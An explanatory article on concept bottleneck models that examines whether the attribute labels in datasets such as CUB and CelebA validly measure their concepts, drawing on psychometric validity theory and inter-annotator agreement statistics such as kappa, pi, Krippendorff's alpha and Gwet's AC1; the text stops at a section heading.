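# Construct validity of the concept labels used to train interpretable layers

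## What are concept labels, and what does an interpretable layer do with them?

In machine learning, a concept is a property that people have a name for and that a model learns to recognise, such as "striped wing" in a photograph of a bird or "joint space narrowing" in an x-ray of a knee. Researchers who work with images usually call these properties attributes. A concept label records a person's judgement of whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in one example. With enough labels, developers can train a concept layer, a layer of a neural network in which each unit matches one concept. The numbers in an ordinary hidden layer have no names, but a person inspecting a concept layer can read "striped wing: 0.94" and decide whether to believe it.

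The best-known design with such a layer is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and standard form, but the idea is older. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used an "attribute layer" to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures, relying instead on descriptions of the animals in terms such as shape and colour. Networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon overtook these early systems in accuracy, and for some years people assumed that using readable concepts meant losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that the loss could be modest when a modern network included a concept layer.

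### One bird, step by step

A concept predictor is a network *g* that turns an input *x* into a list of numbers, one per concept. The bird model that Koh and colleagues trained has 112 concepts, but this example uses three: grey body, black tail and orange bill. If *x* is a photograph of a Heermann's gull, a grey and black gull with an orange bill, *g* might output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Each number is the model's probability that the concept is present, and the list is the predicted concept vector, *ĉ*. The concept vector *c* is the matching list of labels, which should be 1, 1, 1 for this bird.

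A second component *f*, the answer predictor, takes *ĉ* and computes a score for every species. It has no access to the photograph. In the bird model *f* is a single linear layer: it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant. With weights made up for the occasion, two of the scores might be:

- Heermann's gull: grey body + black tail + 4 × orange bill = 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.5
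- California gull: 2.5 + grey body − 3 × orange bill = 2.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 2.8

The higher score wins, so the model answers "California gull". This is wrong, and anyone can see that the cause is the low value, 0.2, that the model predicted for "orange bill". A birdwatcher who can see the bill changes that value to 1. Heermann's gull now scores 5.7 and California gull 0.4, so the model's answer changes to Heermann's gull without any retraining. Replacing a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies, so that the model recomputes its answer, is called an intervention.

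In some versions of the bird model, *f* takes raw scores rather than probabilities, and there is no obvious raw score for "definitely orange". To intervene, Koh and colleagues set a unit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also changed related concepts together, since a person who reports an orange bill has ruled out a yellow one.

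*g* learns to make sensible predictions about bills through the concept loss, which penalizes every mismatch between prediction and label. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual penalty is −log *ĉ* when the label is "present" and −log(1 − *ĉ*) when it is "absent". For our gull, *g* output 0.2 for a bill concept labeled "present", so the penalty is 1.61. If *g* had output 0.9, the penalty would have been 0.11. The task loss works the same way on the final answer, and is large when the model gives the correct species a low probability.

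Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train with these two losses. Independent training keeps *g* and *f* apart: *g* learns from photographs and concept labels, while *f* learns to name species from the concept labels themselves, and only at test time does *f* receive the predictions of *g*. In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from its predictions, which lets *f* adjust to the mistakes that *g* tends to make. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

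task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is a number that the developer picks. With λ near zero the concept labels hardly count, and the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have 112 units. A very large λ approximates sequential training. In between, the task loss also reaches *g*, and can pull the "orange bill" unit away from its labels wherever that helps to tell species apart.

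Task accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match the held-out concept labels, which the developers kept back from training. On birds, in 2020, the joint model named the right species for about 80% of test photographs and the independent and sequential models for about 76%, against 82.5% for an ordinary network of the same shape. Concept accuracy was about 97% for all three concept models, but a model that always answered "absent" would score around 90%, because "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one on average. Koh and colleagues got only about 91% when they trained an ordinary network first and then tried to predict the concepts from its hidden units. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) repeated the bird set-up in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* and got similar figures, 74% for species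 and 96.5% for concepts.

### What the design promises, and what it assumes

The first attraction of an interpretable layer is that people can read the reasons for a prediction. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis. She can change the model's value for joint space narrowing and see whether it still predicts severe arthritis. She learns how the model responds, but nothing about the knee. Swelling, for example, may be an excellent predictor of arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model will still use it.

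The other attraction is that people can correct the model's concepts. If the "bone spur" in the concept layer is really an artefact of the image, the radiologist can overrule it. On the knee x-rays, supplying two concept values cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a severity grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, Park and colleagues found that supplying every concept raised species accuracy to 99.8%. The bird result calls for caution because those experiments use class-level labels, which means each species has one list of concepts, copied to all its photographs. Supplying the whole list therefore comes close to supplying the species name.

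All of this depends on the unit called "orange bill" actually representing orange bills. Koh and colleagues write that interventions are valid to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. Alignment was poor in one of their models, a joint model for x-rays with λ set at only 0.01. When they replaced its concept values with the correct ones, as a radiologist might, its error rose slightly.

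Koh and colleagues propose to estimate how good the alignment is by measuring concept accuracy on held-out labels. They caution in a footnote that if the held-out examples are skewed in the same way as the training examples, a model can score well by picking up on spurious correlations. The footnote covers skewed samples, such as a skewed sample of birds, but not possible problems with the labels themselves.

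The letter *c* stands for both the true concepts, which the predictions should align with, and the entries in the label file, which the predictions are compared with. These are the same only if the label file is right. Suppose a crowd worker, going too fast, marks our gull's orange bill as absent. If *g* now correctly outputs 0.9, the concept loss is 2.30, which is higher than the 1.61 when *g* was wrong and the label was correct. Training therefore pushes the network towards the worker's mistake. Holding labels back does not help, because the held-out labels come from the same workers answering the same questions, so any mistakes they share appear in both the training and the held-out labels.

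Suppose a model matches the labels for a yes-or-no concept 97% of the time, and the labels describe the birds correctly 80% of the time. The model then describes the birds correctly between 77% and 83% of the time. It is 77% if every disagreement with the labels is a new error, and 83% if every disagreement corrects a wrong label. The published concept accuracy is 97% in both cases, and the test set can't be used to tell them apart.

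The intervention results have the same weakness. In the 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist or birdwatcher with what they call an oracle, a procedure that looks up the concept's value in the dataset's labels and gives it to the model. They concede that this makes the bird results optimistic, because it assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all members of a species look alike. A real person who correctly disagreed with the labels might do worse than the oracle.

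Even the 80% in that arithmetic rests on the assumption that there is a fact about each bird for the label to match. For an orange bill this seems safe, because one could take a second photograph in better light or ask an ornithologist. For other concepts there is less to check the label against, and whether there is anything at all depends on who made the labels and what they were looking at.

### Who supplied the labels

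Four datasets recur in work on concept layers and attributes, and their labels come from quite different people.

| Dataset | Content | Number of concepts | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 312, in 28 groups | Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities | 40 | A professional labelling company |
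| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal | 85 | Participants in psychology experiments, who rated kinds of animal and not photographs |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 observations of single knees, from 4,172 patients | 18, of which the 2020 bottleneck models used 10 | Radiologists |

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) took the attributes in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* from an online tool for identifying birds and collected labels for each photograph. They warned that such labels are open to "a larger degree of annotation error and user subjectivity" than species names. Koh and colleagues found the labels noisy enough to replace with a majority vote per species before training, which produced the class-level lists.

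Animals with Attributes 2 is unusual because its labels are 25 years older than its pictures. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) describes gathering new photographs for the 50 animals of an earlier dataset and keeping that dataset's attributes unchanged. According to the dataset's official page, by the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2017), the pictures date from 2016 and the attribute table goes back to a 1991 psychology study by Osherson and colleagues. Participants in that study rated how strongly each of 48 species goes with each of 85 features, such as "is gray", "is active" and "lives in water" (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009). Cow and dolphin were missing, so Kemp and Tenenbaum later collected ratings for them from thirteen people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These labels too are class-level. A photograph of an otter asleep on a rock has the same values for "is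 active" and "lives in water" as every other otter photograph, and nobody looked at the photograph to assign them. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether one takes the label to describe the animal in the picture or otters in general.

The face and knee labels are instance-level, meaning that an annotator judged each image separately, or was at least supposed to. The knee annotators were trained x-ray readers, though for most concepts only one of them read each image. For the faces, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) report in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* that a professional labelling company marked forty attributes in every photograph, over eight million labels in total. They say little else about how the company did it.

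Some language models now have concept layers too. One of them, Steerling, has a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Many text models now use concepts proposed by other language models (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026). Developers often have a language model write the concept labels as well, which *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes to the amount of expert labour that human annotation takes.

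The forty attributes in CelebA show how much concepts can differ within one dataset. An early network that Liu and colleagues trained on them matched the label for "eyeglasses" in 99% of test photographs, the label for "high cheekbones" in 87% and the label for "oval face" in 66%. Anyone who doubts an "eyeglasses" label can settle the matter by looking at the picture again. A second look is much less likely to settle a doubt about "high cheekbones", because one annotator may go by the bone, another by the way a smile lifts the cheek, and a third by comparison with the last few faces on the screen. An accuracy of 87% could therefore come from a network that falls short of good labels, or from one that has learned about as much as anybody could from inconsistent labels. Telling these apart requires examining the label itself, to find out whether "high cheekbones" measures anything that people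 agree on.

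## What would it mean for an attribute label to measure something?

In psychology, the property that a measurement should capture is called a construct, as distinct from the recorded scores. A questionnaire can give a student a score for anxiety, for example, but nobody can observe the anxiety directly to check the score. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. When an annotator marks whether a face in a photograph has high cheekbones, the construct is having high cheekbones and the score is the tick or the blank. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about what justifies reading a score as a measure of a construct, and their answers lead to different conclusions about some of the labels in the main attribute datasets.

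### Expected relations

An employer who wants a test to predict sales can check it by comparing applicants' scores with what they later sell. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote for psychologists who want to measure a quality, or construct, that no single outcome adequately defines. They proposed writing down how the construct should relate to other things, then testing whether the scores relate to those things in the same way. They called these expected relations a nomological network, and required that at least some of them involve things people can observe.

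In their worked example, an imaginary test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one. If the results had been different, the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment could have been at fault, and one failed prediction would not have shown which.

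A label such as "receding hairline" has a small network of expected relationships. Older men should get the label more often than younger men, men more often than women, and the same man should get the same label in two photographs taken in the same week. A researcher can check all of this without knowing the right label for any face. It is much harder to say what relationships to expect for "oval face". If there are none, the label has no construct to measure by Cronbach and Meehl's standard.

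They also point out that evidence about what a test measures persuades only people who define the trait the same way. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't. Annotators have the same problem with "high cheekbones" if some judge by bone structure and others by how much a smile lifts the cheeks.

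Cronbach and Meehl imagine someone checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist had rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. His ratings have no more authority than the test. When a developer measures concept accuracy against held-out labels, the labels likewise have no more authority than the concept layer, so a match shows only that the two measures agree.

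Agreement is also easier to get when the measures resemble each other. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. They treated agreement between methods as different as possible as evidence of validity, which they called convergent evidence, though they drew no sharp line between reliability and validity. They also required discriminant evidence, meaning that a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of things it is supposed to differ from.

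Data on schoolchildren from 1934 show why they wanted both. Pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings were consistent, with reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.89. But ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty. A word-association test also measured each trait, and its scores correlated only 0.13 with the ratings for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. These correlations were low partly because the test was unreliable, but the pupils' ratings may still have mostly reflected who was well liked.

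Agreement between two crowd workers answering the same question about the same photograph is close to the reliability end of this scale. Measuring the hairline with a ruler, or having a dermatologist examine the man in person, would be a much more independent check on "receding hairline". If every worker ticks "high cheekbones" for smiling faces, adding workers will produce more agreement without making the label a better measure of cheekbones.

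### Interpretation and use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. He counts any coding of consistent behaviour or attributes as a score, including the attributes of objects, so a tick for "black tail" is a score just as an exam mark is.

An interpretation can be wrong because the measure is too narrow, as when annotators judge a "receding hairline" by the middle of the forehead and overlook the temples. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. An interpretation can also be wrong because the measure picks up something irrelevant, as when a smile makes annotators more likely to tick "high cheekbones". He calls this construct-irrelevant variance, and thinks every assessment has both problems to some extent. He also recommends studying how people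 arrive at their answers, for instance by having them think aloud. For a concept label, one of the easiest checks would be to sit beside ten annotators and ask what they are looking at.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument for a stated interpretation and use. One writes out the inferences that lead from the observation to the decision, and then looks for evidence for each. For "bone spur" in a knee x-ray, the chain might run as follows:

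1. The reader applied the scoring rules correctly to this image.
2. Another reader, or the same one next week, would have given the same score.
3. The knee itself has a spur, and the mark is no artefact of the image.
4. A doctor who disagrees with the model's value is therefore right to replace it and to rely on the new grade.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for medical educators, advises collecting evidence on the most questionable assumption in the chain. For the knee labels, that may be the inference from the image to the state of the bone. The "high cheekbones" label may have a more basic problem, because Kane does not count an interpretation as valid unless it is well defined. If the labelling company gave its staff only those two words, the label has no defined interpretation to validate yet.

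Messick worried that such arguments can leave out an assumption. In an earlier paper, Kane had defended a test for placing students in algebra or calculus by examining seven assumptions. Messick objected that none of them concerned the total score, which lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. With concept labels, it is similarly easy to miss the assumption that a yes-or-no label is adequate for properties that come in degrees, because someone chose that format at the outset.

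Theorists still disagree about how much of this the word "validity" should cover. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word combines two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people take it to mean, and whether they should use it for some purpose. Shepard (2016) wants validation organised around particular uses, and she calls Messick's chart of the aspects of validity a mistake because it separates aspects that belong together. Cizek's separation has some merit, since how well an "attractive" label measures attractiveness doesn't settle whether a company should sort job applicants by it. But a label's purpose often determines what its word should mean, and in those cases Shepard's approach fits better.

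### Existence and cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation with an attribute is not enough. Bathroom scales do not measure height, even though height and weight are correlated. According to Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, validity is a property of instruments for Borsboom and colleagues and a property of inferences for Messick. Validity under the causal definition also does not come in degrees, because the two conditions either hold or fail, though valid instruments can differ in precision.

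Under this definition, a label copied to a photograph is not a valid measure of what the photograph shows, even when it happens to be right. The animal ratings in Animals with Attributes 2 are older than the pictures, so whether a photographed otter is active or asleep cannot have influenced how participants rated otters. The "active" label may still be a valid measure of what the participants believed about otters. A correlation check could miss that the labels don't depend on the pictures. If most otter photographs show water, for example, the "lives in water" labels will agree well with the pictures even though no picture affected them.

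The definition is easier for other labels to meet. If the shape of the bone and smiling both affect whether annotators tick "high cheekbones", the label is valid for both cheekbones and smiling. A person reading "high cheekbones: 0.94" wants to know which one the number mostly reflects, and Borsboom and colleagues' conditions do not establish this. That takes the kind of evidence Campbell and Fiske asked for, such as labels for the same face with and without a smile. The causal question is worth asking first because the answer can rule out a label altogether, but a label that passes still needs the older tests.

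### Seven components

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out a version of these ideas for computer scientists. They treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven components. Here is each one applied to the label "receding hairline".

| Component | What it would require of "receding hairline" |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Someone leafing through the photographs marked "present" should find the labels plausible. |
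| Content validity | The annotators' question should cover the temples as well as the forehead, and exclude hair that is merely thin. |
| Convergent validity | The labels should agree with a sound measure of another kind, such as a dermatologist's examination. |
| Discriminant validity | The labels should go with "grey hair" only as far as ageing links the two. |
| Predictive validity | The labels should help to predict related facts that the annotators did not use, such as the man's recorded age. |
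| Hypothesis validity | The labels should support what people have good reason to believe about hairlines, for example that they recede more often in men than in women. |
| Consequential validity | If a casting agency filters photographs by this label, somebody should find out who loses work because of it. |

Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is not always clear. They credit Messick with the last component, consequential validity, although he declined to treat it as a separate type. In his view, harm counts against a measure's validity when it happens because the measure left out part of the construct or picked up something irrelevant. For example, an actor might lose work because annotators mistook his high forehead for a receding hairline. An actor whose hairline really has receded may have an equally good complaint, but about the agency rather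 than the label's validity.

Jacobs and Wallach include only stability over time in reliability. They leave out agreement between raters because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. For concept labels, reliability must also include this agreement, because the annotators are the measuring instrument.

They also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make the same complaint about language models that grade text. Researchers justify these graders by their correlation with human judgements, which may not be valid either.

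A case in Jacobs and Wallach's paper shows that a label can be recorded without error and still fail to measure the intended attribute. Some American health programmes wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, and treated the cost of care, as predicted by models, as a measure of that need. Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, so their past costs differed greatly. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

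### Three kinds of attribute

"Valid" cannot mean quite the same thing for every attribute, because what makes a label correct differs from one attribute to another.

The label "Eyeglasses" refers to a physical fact, whether the person in the photograph is wearing glasses. That fact determines whether the label is correct, and it also causes the label, because the annotator sees the frames and ticks the box. If annotators tick the box for 95 of every 100 wearers and for 2 of every 100 other people, those two rates describe the label's quality almost completely. When annotators disagree about a photograph, some of them have made a mistake, and a better photograph would normally show which ones.

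"Receding hairline" is vague and needs a cut-off. Let *h* be the height of the hairline as a share of the length of the face, and suppose that each annotator ticks the box when *h* is above a personal cut-off. Anna's cut-off is 0.35 and Ben's is 0.40. They label 1,000 photographs, of which 700 have *h* below 0.35, 100 fall between the two cut-offs and 200 are above 0.40. Anna and Ben will disagree about 100 photographs, even though both judge the height of every hairline perfectly. Neither is wrong, because nobody has defined where "receding" begins.

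The ticks are a valid but coarse measure of *h*, because *h* exists and causes the ticks, and a tick from Ben means that *h* exceeds 0.40. Whether they are also a valid measure of the yes-or-no property "receding" has no answer until someone fixes *t*. With many annotators per photograph, the share who tick the box rises with *h*, which recovers some of the gradation that a single tick loses. A majority vote discards that gradation again and puts the cut-off roughly where the median annotator has it. Similarly, radiologists could measure a joint space in millimetres, but they would still have to agree on how small the gap must be to count as narrowed.

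A hairline recedes over time, so a single photograph cannot show that it is receding. A man who has had a high forehead since childhood can have the same *h* as a man who is losing his hair. If the intended construct is hair loss, a precise cut-off on *h* would make the "receding hairline" label more consistent but would not solve this problem.

Attractiveness consists in how people respond to a face. If 60% of some group would call a face attractive, about 40% of annotators drawn at random from that group will leave the box blank without having misperceived anything. The label can still measure the share of the group that finds the face attractive, but one annotator's answer is a poor estimate of that share. It matches the majority view of this face only 60% of the time, whereas the majority vote of 25 annotators would match it about 85% of the time. The estimate always applies to a particular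 group, so if the annotators are the staff of one labelling company, a score of "attractive: 0.94" is a forecast of what that company's staff would tick.

The theories of validity give different answers for this attribute. The label could do rather well by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, for instance if it predicted how strangers in another city rate the same faces. Its validity under the causal definition depends on what one takes the attribute to be. A group's tastes exist and affect its members' ticks, so the ticks can be a valid measure of how faces strike that group. If someone takes the ticks to measure a property of the face that doesn't depend on who is looking, there may be no such property to measure. Messick adds that the name of a construct carries value judgements of its own, often unnoticed. Calling a unit "attractive" invites people to read it as describing the face itself,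 in a way that "staff at one company would tick this" does not.

Many attributes are mixtures. "High cheekbones" describes something physical, but it has no agreed cut-off and quite possibly also reflects the annotator's response to the face. An annotator who associates high cheekbones with good looks may tick the box more readily for faces he likes.

### Glasses on top of the head

A practical developer might reply that these concerns apply only to psychology. Psychologists need indirect evidence of anxiety because they can't see it, but anyone can see a pair of glasses. On this view, annotators simply observe visible attributes, and the remedy for their occasional mistakes is more careful annotators.

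Two annotators can agree about everything in a photograph and still label it differently. If a woman has her glasses pushed up on top of her head, one annotator may tick "eyeglasses" and another may leave it blank, though both have seen the glasses and where they sit. A better camera or a third look would not settle the disagreement, because it is about whether "eyeglasses" means that there are glasses in the photograph, that the woman is wearing them, or that she has lenses in front of her eyes. Choosing among these meanings requires knowing what the label will be used for. The right answer is "absent" for a system that needs a clear view of the eyes, but probably "present" for one that helps to find her in a crowd.

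Even a visible attribute needs a definition. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height, which most people would call directly observable. Whoever measures it has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a person in a wheelchair, sitting height may be more relevant. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four steps in designing a measurement: identifying the broad concept, defining it explicitly, devising a procedure for labelling or scoring, and applying that procedure to data. Someone who gives annotators only the word "eyeglasses" has skipped the second step. Messick would not exempt visible attributes either, since for him construct validity applies to every interpretation of a score, not only to "theoretical constructs".

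The developer is still right about a good deal. Cronbach and Meehl reserved construct validation for qualities that no accepted criterion defines, and they allowed that some constructs come very close to "pure description". Once the instructions define glasses as "lenses in front of the eyes", the label has such a criterion and doesn't need a network of laws to validate it. Anyone using the label needs to know only its error rate, which a careful second look at a few hundred photographs will give.

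The missing definition may also matter very little, depending on the pictures. Suppose 60 of 1,000 portraits include glasses, and in one of them the glasses are on the head. The choice of definition then affects one label in a thousand, and a developer can reasonably ignore it. But if 60 of 1,000 holiday photographs include glasses, and in 20 of them the glasses are on the head, a third of the positive labels would depend on a decision nobody had made, even with the same word and the same annotators.

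The objection fails when developers extend it from "eyeglasses" to the other 39 CelebA attributes. If people simply observe an attribute, careful observers working independently should give the same answer. For "eyeglasses", they disagree on a few odd photographs. For "receding hairline", they could disagree about every man whose hairline falls between their cut-offs, and for "attractive", there is little reason to expect agreement at all. Developers can measure how often observers agree on each attribute by having several people label the same pictures.

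## How is agreement between annotators measured, and what does it show?

Researchers measure agreement by having at least two people label the same photographs independently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of photographs that two annotators label the same way. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators label 1,000 CelebA photographs for all forty attributes. The annotators disagreed about 17 photographs for "mouth slightly open" and 18 for "bald", so raw agreement was 98.3% and 98.2%.

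These figures are similar, but high agreement is easier to reach by chance when a label is rare. About half the celebrities have their mouths slightly open, while very few are bald. Two annotators who each ticked "bald" for a random 3% of photographs would agree about 94% of the time, nearly always because both left the label blank. If they each ticked "mouth slightly open" for a random half of the photographs, they would agree only about 50% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this difference.

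### Kappa and pi

Let *a* be the raw agreement and *e* the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. The usual correction is

(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The fraction's denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance, and its numerator is how much agreement beyond chance the annotators reached. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

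Cohen's kappa (1960) and Scott's pi (1955) both use this formula but estimate *e* differently. Suppose one annotator ticks a box for a share *p*₁ of the photographs, the other ticks it for a share *p*₂, and *p* is the average of the two.

- For kappa, *e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).
- For pi, *e* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Wu and colleagues do not report how often their annotators ticked each box, so a worked example has to assume some rates. In a set of 10,136 CelebA photographs for which they do give counts, the dataset's own labels mark 48.6% as "mouth slightly open" and 3.0% as "bald". If both annotators ticked the boxes at these rates, kappa and pi are the same:

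| | Mouth slightly open | Bald |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of "yes" | 0.486 | 0.030 |
| Raw agreement, *a* | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Chance agreement, *e* | 0.486² + 0.514² = 0.500 | 0.030² + 0.970² = 0.942 |
| Kappa | (0.983 − 0.500) / 0.500 = 0.97 | (0.982 − 0.942) / 0.058 = 0.69 |

The counts explain the gap. At a rate of 3%, each annotator labels 30 people bald, and with 18 disagreements, only 21 people are labeled bald by both. For open mouths, the annotators share about 478 out of 486.

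Kappa for "bald" depends heavily on how often the annotators are assumed to have ticked the box. The audit by Wu and colleagues found that many of CelebA's "bald" labels are wrong, and the true share may be nearer 2%. If the annotators ticked the box for 2.1% of the photographs, the same 18 disagreements give a kappa of only 0.56. For open mouths, raising the assumed rate to 63%, the share in a corrected version of the labels, lowers kappa only from 0.97 to 0.96.

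Kappa and pi differ when one annotator says "yes" more often than the other. Anna and Ben, with their cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.40 for "receding hairline", ticked 300 and 200 of 1,000 photographs and agreed on 900. That makes kappa 0.737 and pi 0.733. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend pi for judging a labelling procedure that others will use. The difference between Anna's and Ben's habits is part of what makes the procedure unreliable, but kappa partly offsets it by using a lower estimate of chance agreement.

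They do see a use for kappa. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one recommend the same share, their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists. But the two coefficients are usually about as close as they are for Anna and Ben, and the difference shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

### More annotators, missing votes and ordered grades

In 1971, Fleiss extended pi to more than two annotators by counting the pairs who agree. If four of a photograph's five annotators tick the box, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the photograph scores 0.6. The average score over all photographs is *a*, and *e* is calculated from the pooled rate of ticking, as before. Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, although it estimates chance agreement the way Scott did. Artstein and Poesio point out that many papers that report "kappa" are reporting a form of pi.

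Crowd workers rarely all label the same photographs, and medical readers often give grades instead of ticks. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole dataset. The calculation uses whatever pairs exist, so it still works when some votes are missing. For yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost identical to pi, and the "bald" example again gives 0.69.

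For graded labels, the researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. Suppose two radiologists grade joint space narrowing from 0 to 3 in five knees. They agree on four, one at each grade. On the fifth, the first radiologist says 0 and the second says 1. If all disagreements count the same, alpha is 0.76. If disagreements are weighted by the squared difference between the grades, alpha is 0.93, because the radiologists were only one grade apart. If the second radiologist had said 3 instead, the unweighted alpha would still be 0.76, but the weighted alpha would drop to 0.44.

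The intraclass correlation starts from variance instead of pairs. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

In the knee example, the intraclass correlation is 0.93 when the radiologists are one grade apart and 0.47 when they are three apart, close to the squared version of alpha. Some kinds of intraclass correlation count it as disagreement if one radiologist always grades one step higher than the other, while others ignore this as long as both put the knees in the same order, so a paper should specify which kind it used. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa and pi are also intraclass correlations, under different statistical models.

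| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, yes-or-no or unordered labels | Scott's pi, or Cohen's kappa if only these two annotators matter |
| Several annotators, the same number of votes for every photograph | Fleiss's extension of pi |
| Two annotators, ordered grades | Weighted kappa, in which larger disagreements count for more |
| Any number of annotators, with missing votes or ordered grades | Krippendorff's alpha |
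| Numerical ratings, especially if the researcher will average them | Intraclass correlation |

### The dispute about rare attributes

Many statisticians dislike how far kappa falls when an attribute is rare. If two annotators each label 95% of photographs correctly, whether or not the attribute is present, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 90.5% of photographs however common the attribute is. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the photographs have the attribute, but 0.33 if 3% do. The lower kappa seems unfair because the annotators are just as accurate and only the photographs have changed.

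Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, has a more extreme example, in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both say "present" for 118 of them, they disagree about the other 7, and they never agree on "absent". Their raw agreement is 94%, yet pi is slightly negative, at −0.03. Gwet blames the estimate of chance. In his view, annotators guess only when they are unsure, so agreement by luck can arise only on the items where at least one of them guessed. He approximates the share of such items by 4*p*(1 − *p*) and assumes that guessing produces agreement half the time. This gives

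*e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The resulting coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 for the 125 people. In the CelebA example, it is 0.97 for "mouth slightly open" and 0.98 for "bald".

AC1 has become popular in medicine. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, recommends it after comparing the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, the lowest kappa among four pairs of raters was 0.565, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.757.

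Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that two independent annotators disagree. AC1 therefore rises as an attribute becomes rarer, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say "present" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. The annotators from the start of this section who ticked at random, without looking at the photographs, would have an AC1 of 0.94 for "bald".

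That last figure seems to rule out using AC1 as evidence that annotators can recognise a rare attribute. Kappa also seems less unfair from the point of view of someone using the labels. When 3% of photographs have the attribute, the annotators who are right 95% of the time tick the box for 7.7% of the photographs, but only 37% of those ticks are correct, so their "present" labels are poor. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on similar grounds. They show that for a rare attribute, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's "present" labels that the other annotator also gave. For "bald", that share is 21 out of 30.

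Gwet's example shows that a coefficient can hide how little evidence there is. With no agreed case of "absent" among 125 people, nobody can tell whether those raters could recognise an absence. An older remedy, the coefficient S, sets chance agreement at one half for every yes-or-no question, but it hides the same problem and gives about 0.96 for "bald". Publishing the four counts (both "yes", both "no" and the two kinds of disagreement) would be better than publishing any of these coefficients alone, and readers could then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

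### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

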